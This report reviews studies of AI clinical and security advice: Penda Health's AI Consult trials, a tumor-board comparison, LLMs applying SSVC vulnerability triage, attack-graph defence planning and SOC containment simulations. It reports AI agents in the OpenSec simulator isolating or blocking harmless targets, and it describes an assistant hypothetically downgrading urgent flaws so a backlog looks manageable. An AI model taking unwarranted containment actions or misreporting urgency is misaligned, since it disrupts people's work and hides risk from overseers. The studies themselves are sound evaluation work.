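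Some mismatches remained after the changes. In a later survey, clinicians asked for advice based on locally available drugs and current Kenyan guidelines. One said the tool gave red alerts for injections even when the clinician had explained in the notes that the patient was vomiting everything.

### Fewer errors in patients' records

Korom and colleagues then compared 57 clinicians who had the second version with 49 who did not. Within each clinic, Penda had assigned clinicians to the two groups in a way equivalent to random allocation. The study ran from January 30 to April 18, 2025, and covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics.

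A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool. They scored the medical history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

During the first month, an induction period, clinicians had training but little further encouragement. Penda began active support in March. Colleagues who used the tool well coached others, managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care, and each clinician learned how their response to red alerts compared with their peers'. The table shows how much lower the error rate was for clinicians with the tool in each period. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

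| Type of error | Reduction during induction | Reduction with active support |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

With active support, the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. This implies that these errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 49%, so they remained common.

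Penda also tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last response about some part of the visit was red. For clinicians without the tool, Penda ran it silently to see which alerts they would have received. At the start, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. The rate later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits with a red first response fell from 45% to 35%.

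Active support probably helped, but the study can't show how much, because Penda fixed the slow responses during the same induction month and clinicians were gaining experience throughout. An infant's death during induction shows why it matters how advice reaches clinicians. AI Consult had recommended oxygen for the infant, who had vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels. Red alerts did not yet appear reliably, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

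The ratings have several weaknesses as evidence about care. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, with kappas from 0.22 to 0.29. They read notes without seeing patients, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in documentation. The physicians knew what resources the clinics generally had, so they could partly account for fit, but they didn't know what was in stock on a given day. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and helped analyze it.

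Treatment errors fell by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits, but by 12.7% according to the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that LLM judges may give higher ratings to notes that an LLM has already checked.

The median visit also lasted longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). If every visit took 3.4 minutes longer, a clinician who saw 30 patients in a shift would need about 100 extra minutes.

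Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39% of them. Of those who had seen a clinician who had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Patients' behavior is an unreliable guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for care (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

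### The randomized trial

LLMs had already outscored doctors on written Kenyan cases, but only a trial could show whether their advice helped patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports such a trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

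Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That interval ranges from 45% lower odds of failure with the tool to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure.

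The raw failure rate was slightly lower without the tool, but the adjusted ratio favors the tool. This is probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 1,088 and 401. If patients at Zimmerman had a higher risk of failure regardless of who treated them, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is therefore more informative, and it corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

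The records improved, as in the earlier study. The family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan.

Antibiotic costs were also $0.15 lower per patient with the tool after adjustment, nearly four times the $0.04 that the LLM cost. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the $0.04 leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the tool. Clinicians gave antibiotics to feverish patients about as often in both groups (76% with the tool and 79% without), so they may have saved money by choosing cheaper drugs.

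### Why better plans did not clearly reduce treatment failure

The trial makes a large benefit unlikely. It tells us less about why any benefit was small.

**Treatment failure was rare.** Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If failures instead fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the rate would drop only from 2% to 1.74%. By a standard calculation, detecting that drop would require about 85,000 patients, or nearly 130,000 after allowing for the grouping of patients by clinician, as the trial did. A trial of this size could therefore easily miss a benefit in line with the earlier results. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, also points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients recover whatever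 the clinician does.

**The follow-up lasted only 14 days.** High blood pressure can take years to cause harm, and a heart defect like the one Njeri found could go unnoticed in that time. But longer follow-up would reveal a benefit only if the tool had changed care for such conditions. For high blood pressure, there was no sign of a delayed benefit: 17% of newly diagnosed patients started treatment in the group with the tool and 24% in the group without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

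**Clinicians often did not fully follow the advice.** The family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians had followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The physicians judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

These figures make limited uptake a plausible explanation, but they don't show what would have happened if clinicians had followed more alerts. Comparing patients whose clinicians followed the advice with those whose clinicians ignored it would be misleading, since clinicians may take alerts more seriously when a patient is very ill. To find out, researchers would have to randomize the active support as well as the tool. Clinicians without the tool may also have learned from it. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some of them had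 probably used it before.

**The trial used an old model**, GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026. The physicians judged 92% of the advice in the red alerts they reviewed to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, so bad alerts were probably not the main problem. But that figure doesn't measure how many dangers the model missed, and a newer model might catch more. OpenAI has written of Penda's tool that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor." That may be right, but OpenAI sells the models, and the trial did not compare two of them.

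**The advice may not have addressed the obstacles to care.** With the tool, clinicians classified 1,447 patients as at risk of diabetes and tested 74 of them (5.1%). Without it, they tested 5.8%. Perhaps the test cost too much, the patients were in a hurry, or the clinicians saw no need for it. If cost was the obstacle, another reminder to test would not help. The published results don't show which of these reasons applied, or how often patients could not afford a recommended drug.

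The trial can't separate poor fit from ordinary reluctance to follow advice, because its data don't distinguish clinicians who ignore an alert from those who cannot act on it. It would help if the red pop-up let clinicians choose a reason for not following the advice, such as "out of stock", "patient cannot pay" or "I disagree". Penda's clinics have their own laboratories and pharmacies, so practical obstacles may be more common elsewhere.

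### Agreement with a tumor board

A hospital can also compare AI advice with the decision of the people who know the case. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*) did this with the tumor board at a university hospital in Mainz, Germany. A tumor board is a meeting where surgeons, cancer doctors, radiologists and other specialists agree on a patient's treatment. For 17 patients with head and neck cancer, they gave the board's registration documents to two small LLMs running on an ordinary laptop, so the data stayed inside the hospital. The board made its decision first and then read the models' recommendations.

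| | gemma-3-12b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure | 16 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Gave the board's first-line treatment as its own first choice | 6 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Ratings that called the advice potentially hazardous | 27% | 17% |

The board changed one recommendation. Gemma-3-12b had pointed out an incidental finding on a scan that nobody had followed up.

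The researchers sorted the board members' comments about hazards into factual errors, misreadings of the case, reasoning errors and language errors. They had no category for local circumstances, so the study can't show how many disagreements came from the hospital's equipment, staff or waiting times. Some disagreements did come from the patient's circumstances. For example, the models sometimes made the contextual error of ignoring earlier radiotherapy, although it was in the documents they received.

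The clearest sign of poor fit with the hospital's workflow was how gpt-oss-20b handled PET-CT, a scan that can show where a cancer has spread. The board recommended the scan as the next step for one of the 17 patients, and another had already had one. The model brought it up for 13 patients, and for 5 of those it made further advice conditional on the scan. Board members objected that it should have given a plan for each possible result, so that treatment would not have to wait. Buhr and colleagues note that LLMs don't take account of limited resources or time pressure unless the prompt describes them.

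Agreement with the board is only a rough measure of fit. The board knew things about the hospital and its patients that may not have been on the forms, but it also missed the finding on the scan. The study covered only 17 patients and two small models, so it is weak evidence of how often a leading model would agree with the board.

### What clinicians want from the advice

Buhr and colleagues told the models to write at most 100 words. The board's recommendations had a median of 20 words, compared with 105 for gpt-oss-20b and 256 for gemma-3-12b. A Dutch study, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, November 2026), helps explain why clinicians might prefer short advice they can act on. It reanalyzed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts.

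The clinicians wanted to know how to use a tool's output in their existing workflow and what to do next, while the AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also valued advice that gave them new information about their case, and they learned what a tool was good for by experimenting with it. They said they had little legal or organizational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty.

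The interviews were about AI decision support in general, and only one of the eight clinicians had professional experience with generative AI. All eight worked in specialized hospitals, so a clinical officer in Nairobi may have different priorities. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a wider review of 21 qualitative case studies, reports the related finding that clinicians often doubted a tool's conclusions about individual patients because it lacked contextual knowledge they had.

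These findings suggest adding two checks to a test of fit. Evaluators could ask clinicians what they would do after reading the advice, and compare their answers with what the advice was meant to prompt. They could also check whether clinicians know whom to call if the advice seems wrong.

### A trial that would randomize fit

None of these studies randomly varied how well the advice fit the organization. Penda's studies compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, and everyone with the tool had the version adapted to Penda. The results therefore can't show how much the adaptation contributed. The tumor board study had no comparison group, and the Dutch study consisted of interviews.

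A trial of fit would compare two versions of a tool that share the same model, national guidelines, alert colors and length limit. Only one would receive the clinic's current constraints, such as drugs in stock, working laboratory tests, prices, staff on shift and hospitals accepting referrals. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to a version, as in the Penda trial.

For many patients, the two versions would give the same advice. Penda's silent mode suggests a way to find the patients for whom they would recommend different actions. For every patient, the system could run both versions on the clinician's first entry, show only the assigned one and record the other. The researchers would then analyze the patients whose recommendations differed. They could identify these patients in the same way in both groups because the first entry is made before any advice has influenced the clinician.

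The main outcome could be the share of visits in which staff carried out the recommended plan and local doctors judged it right for that patient. It should not be merely whether clinicians followed the advice, because convenient advice is easy to follow even when it is wrong for the patient. Pharmacy and laboratory records would show what staff had done. The doctors should know the clinic's constraints that day but not which version the clinician had seen. They should also consider alternatives outside the clinic, since sending a patient to another pharmacy may be better than prescribing a weaker drug that is in stock.

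Such a trial could be fairly small. If this outcome rose from 40% to 50% of the visits where the versions differ, the researchers would need about 1,150 such visits, with the same allowance for grouping as in the Penda trial. The versions might differ in one visit in five, which is roughly the share of consultations in which reviewers of the first AI Consult saw a constraint to adapt to. The trial would then need to enroll about 5,800 patients. Analyzing every visit would shrink the difference to 2 percentage points and require about 28,000 patients. Either number is feasible because Penda's clinics record over 1,000 visits a day, but neither would be enough to detect a modest change in treatment failure.

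## Deciding which software flaws to fix first

A clinician at Penda decides about one patient at a time, but a security team has more known software flaws than its engineers can fix this week, so it also needs advice about what order to fix them in. The right order depends on the organization, because the same flaw can threaten the electricity supply in one place and a squash-court booking system in another.

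### Why a severity score is not a decision

Many teams start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The base score is the same for every organization because it depends only on characteristics of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether they need a password, and how much of the system they could read, change or shut down.

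Teams often patch every flaw above a fixed severity score, such as 7. If 300 flaws score above 7, the team still has to decide which to fix first. Severity is also a poor predictor of whether anyone will exploit a flaw. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that attackers exploit only 2% to 7% of flaws.

An organization can adjust a CVSS score using optional environmental metrics. It can rate how much it needs the affected system's data to stay secret, the data to stay accurate, and the system to stay available. It can also change the base metrics to match its own network. Under CVSS 3.1, for example, a flaw that gives anyone on the internet complete control of a system scores 9.8. If the organization rates all three needs as low, the score falls to 8.0. If attackers would also have to be on the same local network, it falls to 6.9, which takes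 the flaw from "critical" to "medium". The adjusted score still doesn't establish how soon the organization should patch the flaw.

In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) at Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that the CVSS standard gives no clear advice on turning a score into an action. CVSS also aims only for accuracy within half a point, so a flaw that scores 8.9 has roughly a 40% chance of belonging above the 9.0 line for "critical". Spring and colleagues wanted a method that outputs an action, gives reasons a non-expert can follow, and treats the organization's circumstances as "primary, not optional".

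### How SSVC works

Their answer was Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a set of decision trees in which each answer leads to another question or to a final decision. The 2019 report proposed one tree for organizations that write patches and another for those that apply them. For someone applying a patch, the decision could be "defer", "scheduled" (during regular maintenance), "out-of-band" (at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary) or "immediate" (as fast as possible, even if normal operations have to pause). Spring and colleagues presented the trees as hypotheses for others to test.

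The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses its own version, which has four questions, known as decision points.

| Decision point | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Are attackers using the flaw? | None, public proof of concept, active |
| Automatable | Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding a target to breaking in? | No, yes |
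| Technical impact | How much control over the system does the flaw give? | Partial, total |
| Mission and well-being | How badly would an attack harm the organization's work and people's health and safety? | Low, medium, high |

The 36 possible combinations of answers lead to four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the organization does |
|---|---|
| Track | Fixes the flaw on the normal update schedule |
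| Track\* | Keeps to the normal schedule but watches the flaw closely |
| Attend | Involves supervisors and fixes the flaw sooner than normal |
| Act | Involves leadership and fixes the flaw as soon as possible |

CISA publishes answers to the first three questions in a dataset called Vulnrichment, which had 45,621 records by November 2024. The dataset leaves out mission and well-being because that answer depends on what each organization uses the software for.

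Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw that gives them total control of a machine, but only after an employee opens a file, so they can't automate the whole attack. The flaw affects both a leisure centre in a small town and a company that generates all of a country's electricity.

| Decision point | Power company | Leisure centre |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Active | Active |
| Automatable | No | No |
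| Technical impact | Total | Total |
| Mission and well-being | High | Low |
| **Outcome** | **Act** | **Track** |

A supermarket chain with a medium rating for mission and well-being would get Attend. All three organizations would see the same CVSS base score.

### Four models and 384 flaws

Al Haddad and colleagues tested whether LLMs could answer the four questions. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek R1 records of 384 real flaws and tried twelve prompting techniques, such as including worked examples or asking the model to criticize its own draft. Each prompt also placed the model in one of three invented organizations: the power company, the supermarket chain or the leisure centre. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 165,888 queries, then used ordinary code to run the models' answers through CISA's tree.

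They scored each decision point with F1, which combines precision and recall (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A perfect score is 1. Gemini had the best result on every decision point.

| Decision point | Best F1 | Prompting technique |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.79 | Worked examples with reasoning steps |
| Automatable | 0.66 | Worked examples with reasoning steps |
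| Technical impact | 0.65 | Drafting, criticizing and revising |
| Mission and well-being | 0.43 | Asking the model to imagine the situation |

Worked examples helped most with facts about the flaw. They raised GPT-4o mini's score on exploitation from 0.16 to 0.63. But Gemini scored lower on mission and well-being with the four techniques that included examples (0.32 to 0.33) than with the eight that did not (0.39 to 0.43). The examples may have led it to focus on the flaw rather than the organization.

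The next table compares the final outcomes with the reference outcomes, which the researchers produced by running the reference answers through the same tree. The last row shows what would happen if an adviser always answered Track.

| Adviser | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | No outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 53.5% | 18.6% | 12.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.6% | 43.4% | 4.5% | 24.5% |
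| DeepSeek R1 | 21.5% | 28.7% | 2.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.7% | 64.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Always Track | 78.6% | 0% | 20.6% | 0.8% |

Always answering Track gives higher overall accuracy than any of the models, although it would miss every emergency. SSVC reserves urgent outcomes for a few flaws, so an adviser can score well mostly by not recommending urgent action. An organization should separately count the Act flaws the adviser misses and the false alarms it raises.

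False alarms were the more common error for all four models. For the leisure centre, GPT-4o mini's answers led to Act 42% of the time, equivalent to about 163 of the 384 flaws, while the reference had none. A small team that believed these answers could not tell which flaw to fix first, the same problem it already had with CVSS.

These models were inexpensive even when the researchers chose them, and they are far behind those of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes about exploitation and technical impact. Changing the model would not fix the weakness in how the study measured mission and well-being.

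### A reference answer without a real organization

Vulnrichment has no values for mission and well-being, so the researchers assigned each invented organization one level for all 384 flaws: high for the power company, medium for the supermarket chain and low for the leisure centre.

But even a power company has software that matters little. CISA defines "high" as irreversible harm to the organization's functions or to people's health and safety. A flaw in the generator control software could cause such harm, but a flaw in the canteen's food-ordering software probably could not. A model that rated the canteen flaw "low" would lose marks even though its reasoning was sensible.

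Another reason the test was very easy is that a rule with three lines, one for each organization, would get a perfect score without any information about the flaw. Guessing at random would score about 0.33, but GPT-4o mini, Claude and DeepSeek never scored above 0.27. They may have failed to use the description of the organization, or they may have judged each flaw separately and disagreed with the organization's fixed level. The F1 scores can't distinguish these explanations.

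The final outcomes are better evidence because the same flaws went through the tree for all three organizations, much like a paired-case test in which only the organization changes.

| Share of outcomes that were Track | Leisure centre | Supermarket chain | Power company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 96.1% | 91.7% | 48.2% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 64.7% | 61.5% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.7% | 28.5% | 29.4% |
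| DeepSeek R1 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 17.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.6% | 19.1% | 18.7% |

The reference share falls by 48 percentage points between the leisure centre and the national power company, while no model's share falls by much more than 5. These totals suggest that the models gave both organizations much the same advice, but they aren't a responsiveness score, because changes in opposite directions could cancel out. The reference probably exaggerates how much the advice should change, since it treats every flaw at the power company as a threat to the grid.

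The reference answer describes a type of organization, so a model can match it by sharing the researchers' view of that type. A better measure of fit would use answers from people who know which machine runs the software and what depends on it. Those answers would vary within an organization as well as between organizations.

### Using a bank's own records

Meulien (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Context-Aware Orchestration Framework for Vulnerability Prioritization*, describes a system that gets closer to this. The work is a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, written with the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. When an analyst asks about a flaw, the program follows a fixed sequence:

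1. It looks up the flaw and finds the bank's affected servers.
2. It adds each server's owner, its role and its record of compliance with the bank's security rules.
3. It removes details the question doesn't need.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 writes an answer from what is left.
5. The program checks the answer for missing fields and unsupported claims.

Meulien compared this fixed sequence with a version in which the same model chose what to look up. The test had 14 questions about five flaws and six servers, and used an extract of the bank's records with some details masked. Naming the right servers and naming their owners each counted for 35% of the score, and including other required information counted for 30%. The fixed sequence scored 98.4% and the other version scored 90.0%.

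That gap is weak evidence for the fixed sequence. Both versions scored 100% until Meulien added simulated errors, with higher error rates for the freer version. For instance, the freer version had a 22% chance of skipping a required look-up, compared with 6% for the fixed sequence. Meulien repeated the test with error rates half as high and one and a half times as high, but scaled both versions together, so the freer version's rates were always higher.

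The answer key better shows what context can change. One flaw had a generic rating of medium but affected an important production server, so the expected answer was to raise its priority. Another had a CVSS score of 7.5 but affected only a staging server, used for testing, so the expected answer was to lower it. Both versions of the system got full marks on these questions. For a third flaw, the records listed three affected servers, each with a different owner. The security team could not learn whom to call from CVSS or SSVC.

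The thesis doesn't show how much the added records improved the model's priorities, because every version had access to them. The questions also contained hints, such as the analyst's mention that the server with the 7.5 flaw was "only a staging server". An answer that named the right server and owner but moved the priority in the wrong direction could still have scored 90%, since the direction was only one of three items in the part worth 30%.

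Researchers could follow up by asking the model about each flaw without hints, first with the bank's records and then without them. They could also swap the records so that the flaw on the production server appears on the staging server instead. If the model still gave the flaw the same priority, it would not be using the records.

### Choosing defences for a whole system

Besides patching, an organization can reduce risk by requiring a second login step, dividing its network or monitoring its machines more closely, but it can't afford every option. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested how well LLMs choose among such security controls.

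They used attack graphs, which are maps of the steps an attacker could take to reach a target. Their seven graphs covered threats such as ransomware and an attack on industrial equipment, and the largest had 44 possible routes. Models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok families each chose a set of controls for up to four budgets. The researchers compared these choices with the set that an optimization program found to have the lowest risk:

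risk = the highest value, over all routes, of *p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₖ*.

Each *p* is the attacker's chance of completing one step of a route after the organization has installed its controls. The attacker takes the easiest route, so only the highest value counts.

Suppose an attacker has two routes to a database and the organization can afford one control. A strong control on one route cuts the attacker's chance of success there to 10%, but the other route stays open, so the risk is still 100%. A moderate control that covers both routes cuts the attacker's chance to 40% on each, so the risk is 40%. The organization couldn't identify the better choice from a list of strong controls, because it depends on the layout of the system.

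The LLMs' choices came close to the optimum on the four simpler graphs but fell clearly short on the larger ones. The LLMs received only ratings such as "high" or "medium" for each control, while the optimization program used numbers, so some gap was likely even with good reasoning. The optimum is the best plan for the graph under assumed values for how well each control works, and it may not be the best plan for a real company.

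In the study's graph about stealing payment-card data from shops, Gemini favored a well-known control, point-to-point encryption, which protects card data on its way from the shop to the payment processor. Security experts widely recommend it, but other options covered the routes in this graph better. Four LLM judges consistently ranked Gemini's plan highest when they gave the plans numerical scores, but not when they used categories such as "good" and "bad".

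That is one model's choice on one graph, so it doesn't establish a general tendency. The researchers also replaced all the controls' names with labels such as "control_1", and the judges' scores changed little as long as the judges could still see the graph. This test covered only the judging, so names may still influence what models choose. The judges may also have known something useful about card theft that the graph left out.

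Removing the graph as well made a much larger difference. The judges then gave their highest average score, 5.42 out of 6, to a simple rule of buying the most effective controls first and ignoring the layout, up from 3.77 with the graph. The optimal plan's score fell from 4.77 to 4.31. Without information about the specific system, the judges rewarded generally strong controls, much as an evaluator without the staff roster might reward advice to reboot at midnight.

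A misleading label also raised the judges' scores. Malacaria and Zhang included a deliberately poor plan, which averaged 1.76 out of 6. When they labeled it "optimal defender", its average rose to 3.44. An organization that uses LLM judges to compare security advice should therefore hide from them what each plan is called and who wrote it.

### Adding downtime and staff

None of the four questions in CISA's tree covers how long a system will be down during a patch, who is free to apply it or who has to agree. SSVC uses the harm an attack could do to decide how urgently to act. The burden of acting appears only in the outcomes. For example, the 2019 version allows an organization to pause its normal operations. The hospital with the pump server could get a result of "Act" and still have nobody to reboot the server.

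Meulien notes that a patch may need downtime, clash with a maintenance window or require a service owner's approval, and leaves these matters to people. Malacaria and Zhang account for part of this burden by giving each control an "operational overhead" and limiting the total. But a single total can't show that the same patch can be much more disruptive at noon than at 2 a.m.

Timing can be compared directly. If *p* is the chance of a successful attack during the wait and *L* is the loss it would cause, patching now is worthwhile when

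*p* × *L* > cost of downtime now − cost of downtime later.

Suppose a supermarket chain has to restart the server behind its tills. The restart would cost $40,000 in lost sales at noon, but only $1,000 at 2 a.m. A successful attack would cost $2 million. Restarting at noon costs $39,000 more, so the chain should do so only if the chance of a successful attack in the next 14 hours is above 39,000 / 2,000,000, or about 2%. It can lower that chance while it waits by restricting access to the server.

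Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, but not whether they will attack this server this afternoon. Spring and colleagues avoided numbers in SSVC partly because the data were poor and people disagreed about how to measure things. The same objection applies here. The calculation is still useful as a check, since it's easier to judge whether a risk is well above 2% than to say exactly what it is.

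An evaluation could stay closer to SSVC by keeping its outcome and adding two facts, namely whether a qualified engineer is free and whether the organization allows the downtime. Local experts would then write down the right action for each combination. Their answers might look like this:

| SSVC outcome | Engineer free, downtime allowed | Engineer free, downtime refused | No engineer free |
|---|---|---|---|
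| Act | Patch now | Restrict access now and take the refusal to leadership | Call someone in |
| Attend | Patch in the next window | Restrict access and ask for a window this week | Book the next free engineer ahead of routine work |
| Track | Use the normal schedule | Use the normal schedule | Use the normal schedule |

Evaluators could turn the table into paired cases. The recommended action for an Act flaw should change when the engineer goes home, but the action for a Track flaw should stay the same. The cases should include enough flaws from each row, because about 96% of flaws drawn at random for an organization like the leisure centre would be Track, and an assistant could then do well without looking at the roster.

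The evaluation should also check that the assistant doesn't lower a flaw's urgency because nobody is free to fix it. A flaw rated Act should keep that rating even if it has to wait until Monday for an engineer. If the assistant relabels it as Track, the backlog looks manageable and leadership never learns how much the unstaffed night shift delays urgent fixes. Evaluators can prevent this by scoring urgency and the recommended action separately, and by counting how many Act flaws are waiting for staff or permission.

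## Advice during security incidents

A flaw that SSVC rates as Track can wait for the next maintenance window, but a team that finds an attacker on its network may have only minutes to act. In larger organizations, a team called the security operations center (SOC) usually monitors systems and responds to attacks. According to *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a typical SOC processes 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day, most of them false alarms. Analysts pick out the alerts that matter, investigate them, contain any attack they find, and help restore systems.

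Containment means cutting the attacker off, for example by isolating a computer from the network, blocking an internet address or disabling an account. It usually reduces uptime. An analyst who isolates a company's payroll server stops an attacker from using it to reach other machines, but the company can't pay anybody until someone reconnects it. The company can accept that on most days, but on payday it may prefer a slower response that keeps the server running.

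### What SOC practitioners think of the advice

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost et al., 2026) reports interviews with 25 security operations center (SOC) practitioners from 17 organizations in Europe and the United States. The participants, all of whom had used LLMs, included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers, who attack their own organization's systems to test them. Each participant listed possible uses for LLMs, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, and drew an ideal workflow. The interviewer then asked them to argue against their own design and rate five risks.

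Participants rated writing incident reports as high in both impact and feasibility. They thought incident analysis, which includes working out whether an alert is real, would have a high impact but was not yet feasible.

A Google study suggests that AI can help write incident summaries if a person edits the draft. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), security analysts compared summaries of 50 real incidents. They preferred the original human summary to one written by Gemini 1.5 Flash alone in 61% of comparisons. When an analyst had edited the model's draft, reviewers preferred the edited version in 77% of comparisons and the original in 11%. The model is old, and the study doesn't test containment advice, because a summary describes decisions that people have already made.

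Many of the SOC practitioners complained that LLMs gave generic answers. One manager's LLM kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like an attacker copying files out. If an analyst had isolated the backup server on that advice, the organization would have lost the fresh copy it needs after a real attack. The same manager said models lack information about business priorities and technical context.

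An LLM can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real data theft as a backup. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating SOC reports, criticizes a report for attributing suspicious traffic to "business purposes" without explaining what the traffic was for. A paired test could cover both mistakes by showing the model the same transfer with and without a matching entry in the backup schedule.

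About half of the participants blamed unreliable output on missing context. One engineer pointed to "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data", and another said that many customers own security products that don't work together or that nobody has installed. If they are right, a better model might still flag the backups until someone gave it the schedule. Nearly all participants suggested retrieval (looking up relevant records and adding them to the prompt), but only one mentioned using it. Missing data is only part of the problem, though, because the model's response could have included a question about whether a backup was due.

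Participants disagreed about how serious a mistaken containment action is. One analyst thought that acting late was riskier than acting mistakenly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another considered automated actions too risky, and a manager worried about an LLM isolating a critical server or blocking a partner's domain.

Whether to lock an account depends partly on what it is used for. An office worker locked out at 6 p.m. may lose nothing, but the only doctor on a night shift could lose access to patients' records until morning. Evaluators should therefore record each account's purpose and how soon someone could unlock it, instead of treating all wrongly locked accounts as the same error.

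Most participants wanted LLMs to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. That makes sense when a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check. If the LLM can isolate machines by itself, a false alarm also disrupts work for everyone who depends on the machine.

Thurner and colleagues report security experts' perceptions and did not test the models. They note that the experts may misjudge why an LLM failed. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some complaints may concern models that organizations have since replaced.

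### Containing the right machine and the wrong ones

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured wrong containments by AI models in a simulator. The model reads logs, alerts and emails, and can isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user's account while an attacker advances. Four models each handled 40 incidents.

| Model | Incidents in which it contained something | Incidents with a wrong containment | Share of the incidents it acted in |
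|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |

The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often contained harmless targets too. Claude contained harmless targets in the fewest incidents, largely because it contained nothing in 15 of the 40 incidents. When it acted, it was about as likely as DeepSeek to contain something harmless.

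The simulator's overall score adds 1 point for each correct containment and subtracts half a point for each wrong one, up to a cap, but subtracts nothing for failing to contain the attacker. DeepSeek came first and Claude last. Barnes warns that this score is not enough to decide whether to deploy a model. The score also ignores downtime, so wrongly isolating a spare laptop loses as many points as wrongly isolating the main database. The incidents contained deliberately misleading evidence, and the tested models are well behind those of late 2026, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary incidents or current models.

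Models can also do too little. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on disk snapshots and security alerts from 10 compromised machines. The models reliably found problems that alerts had exposed but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. None fully detected and repaired the damage on any machine.

### Comparing advice with what defenders did

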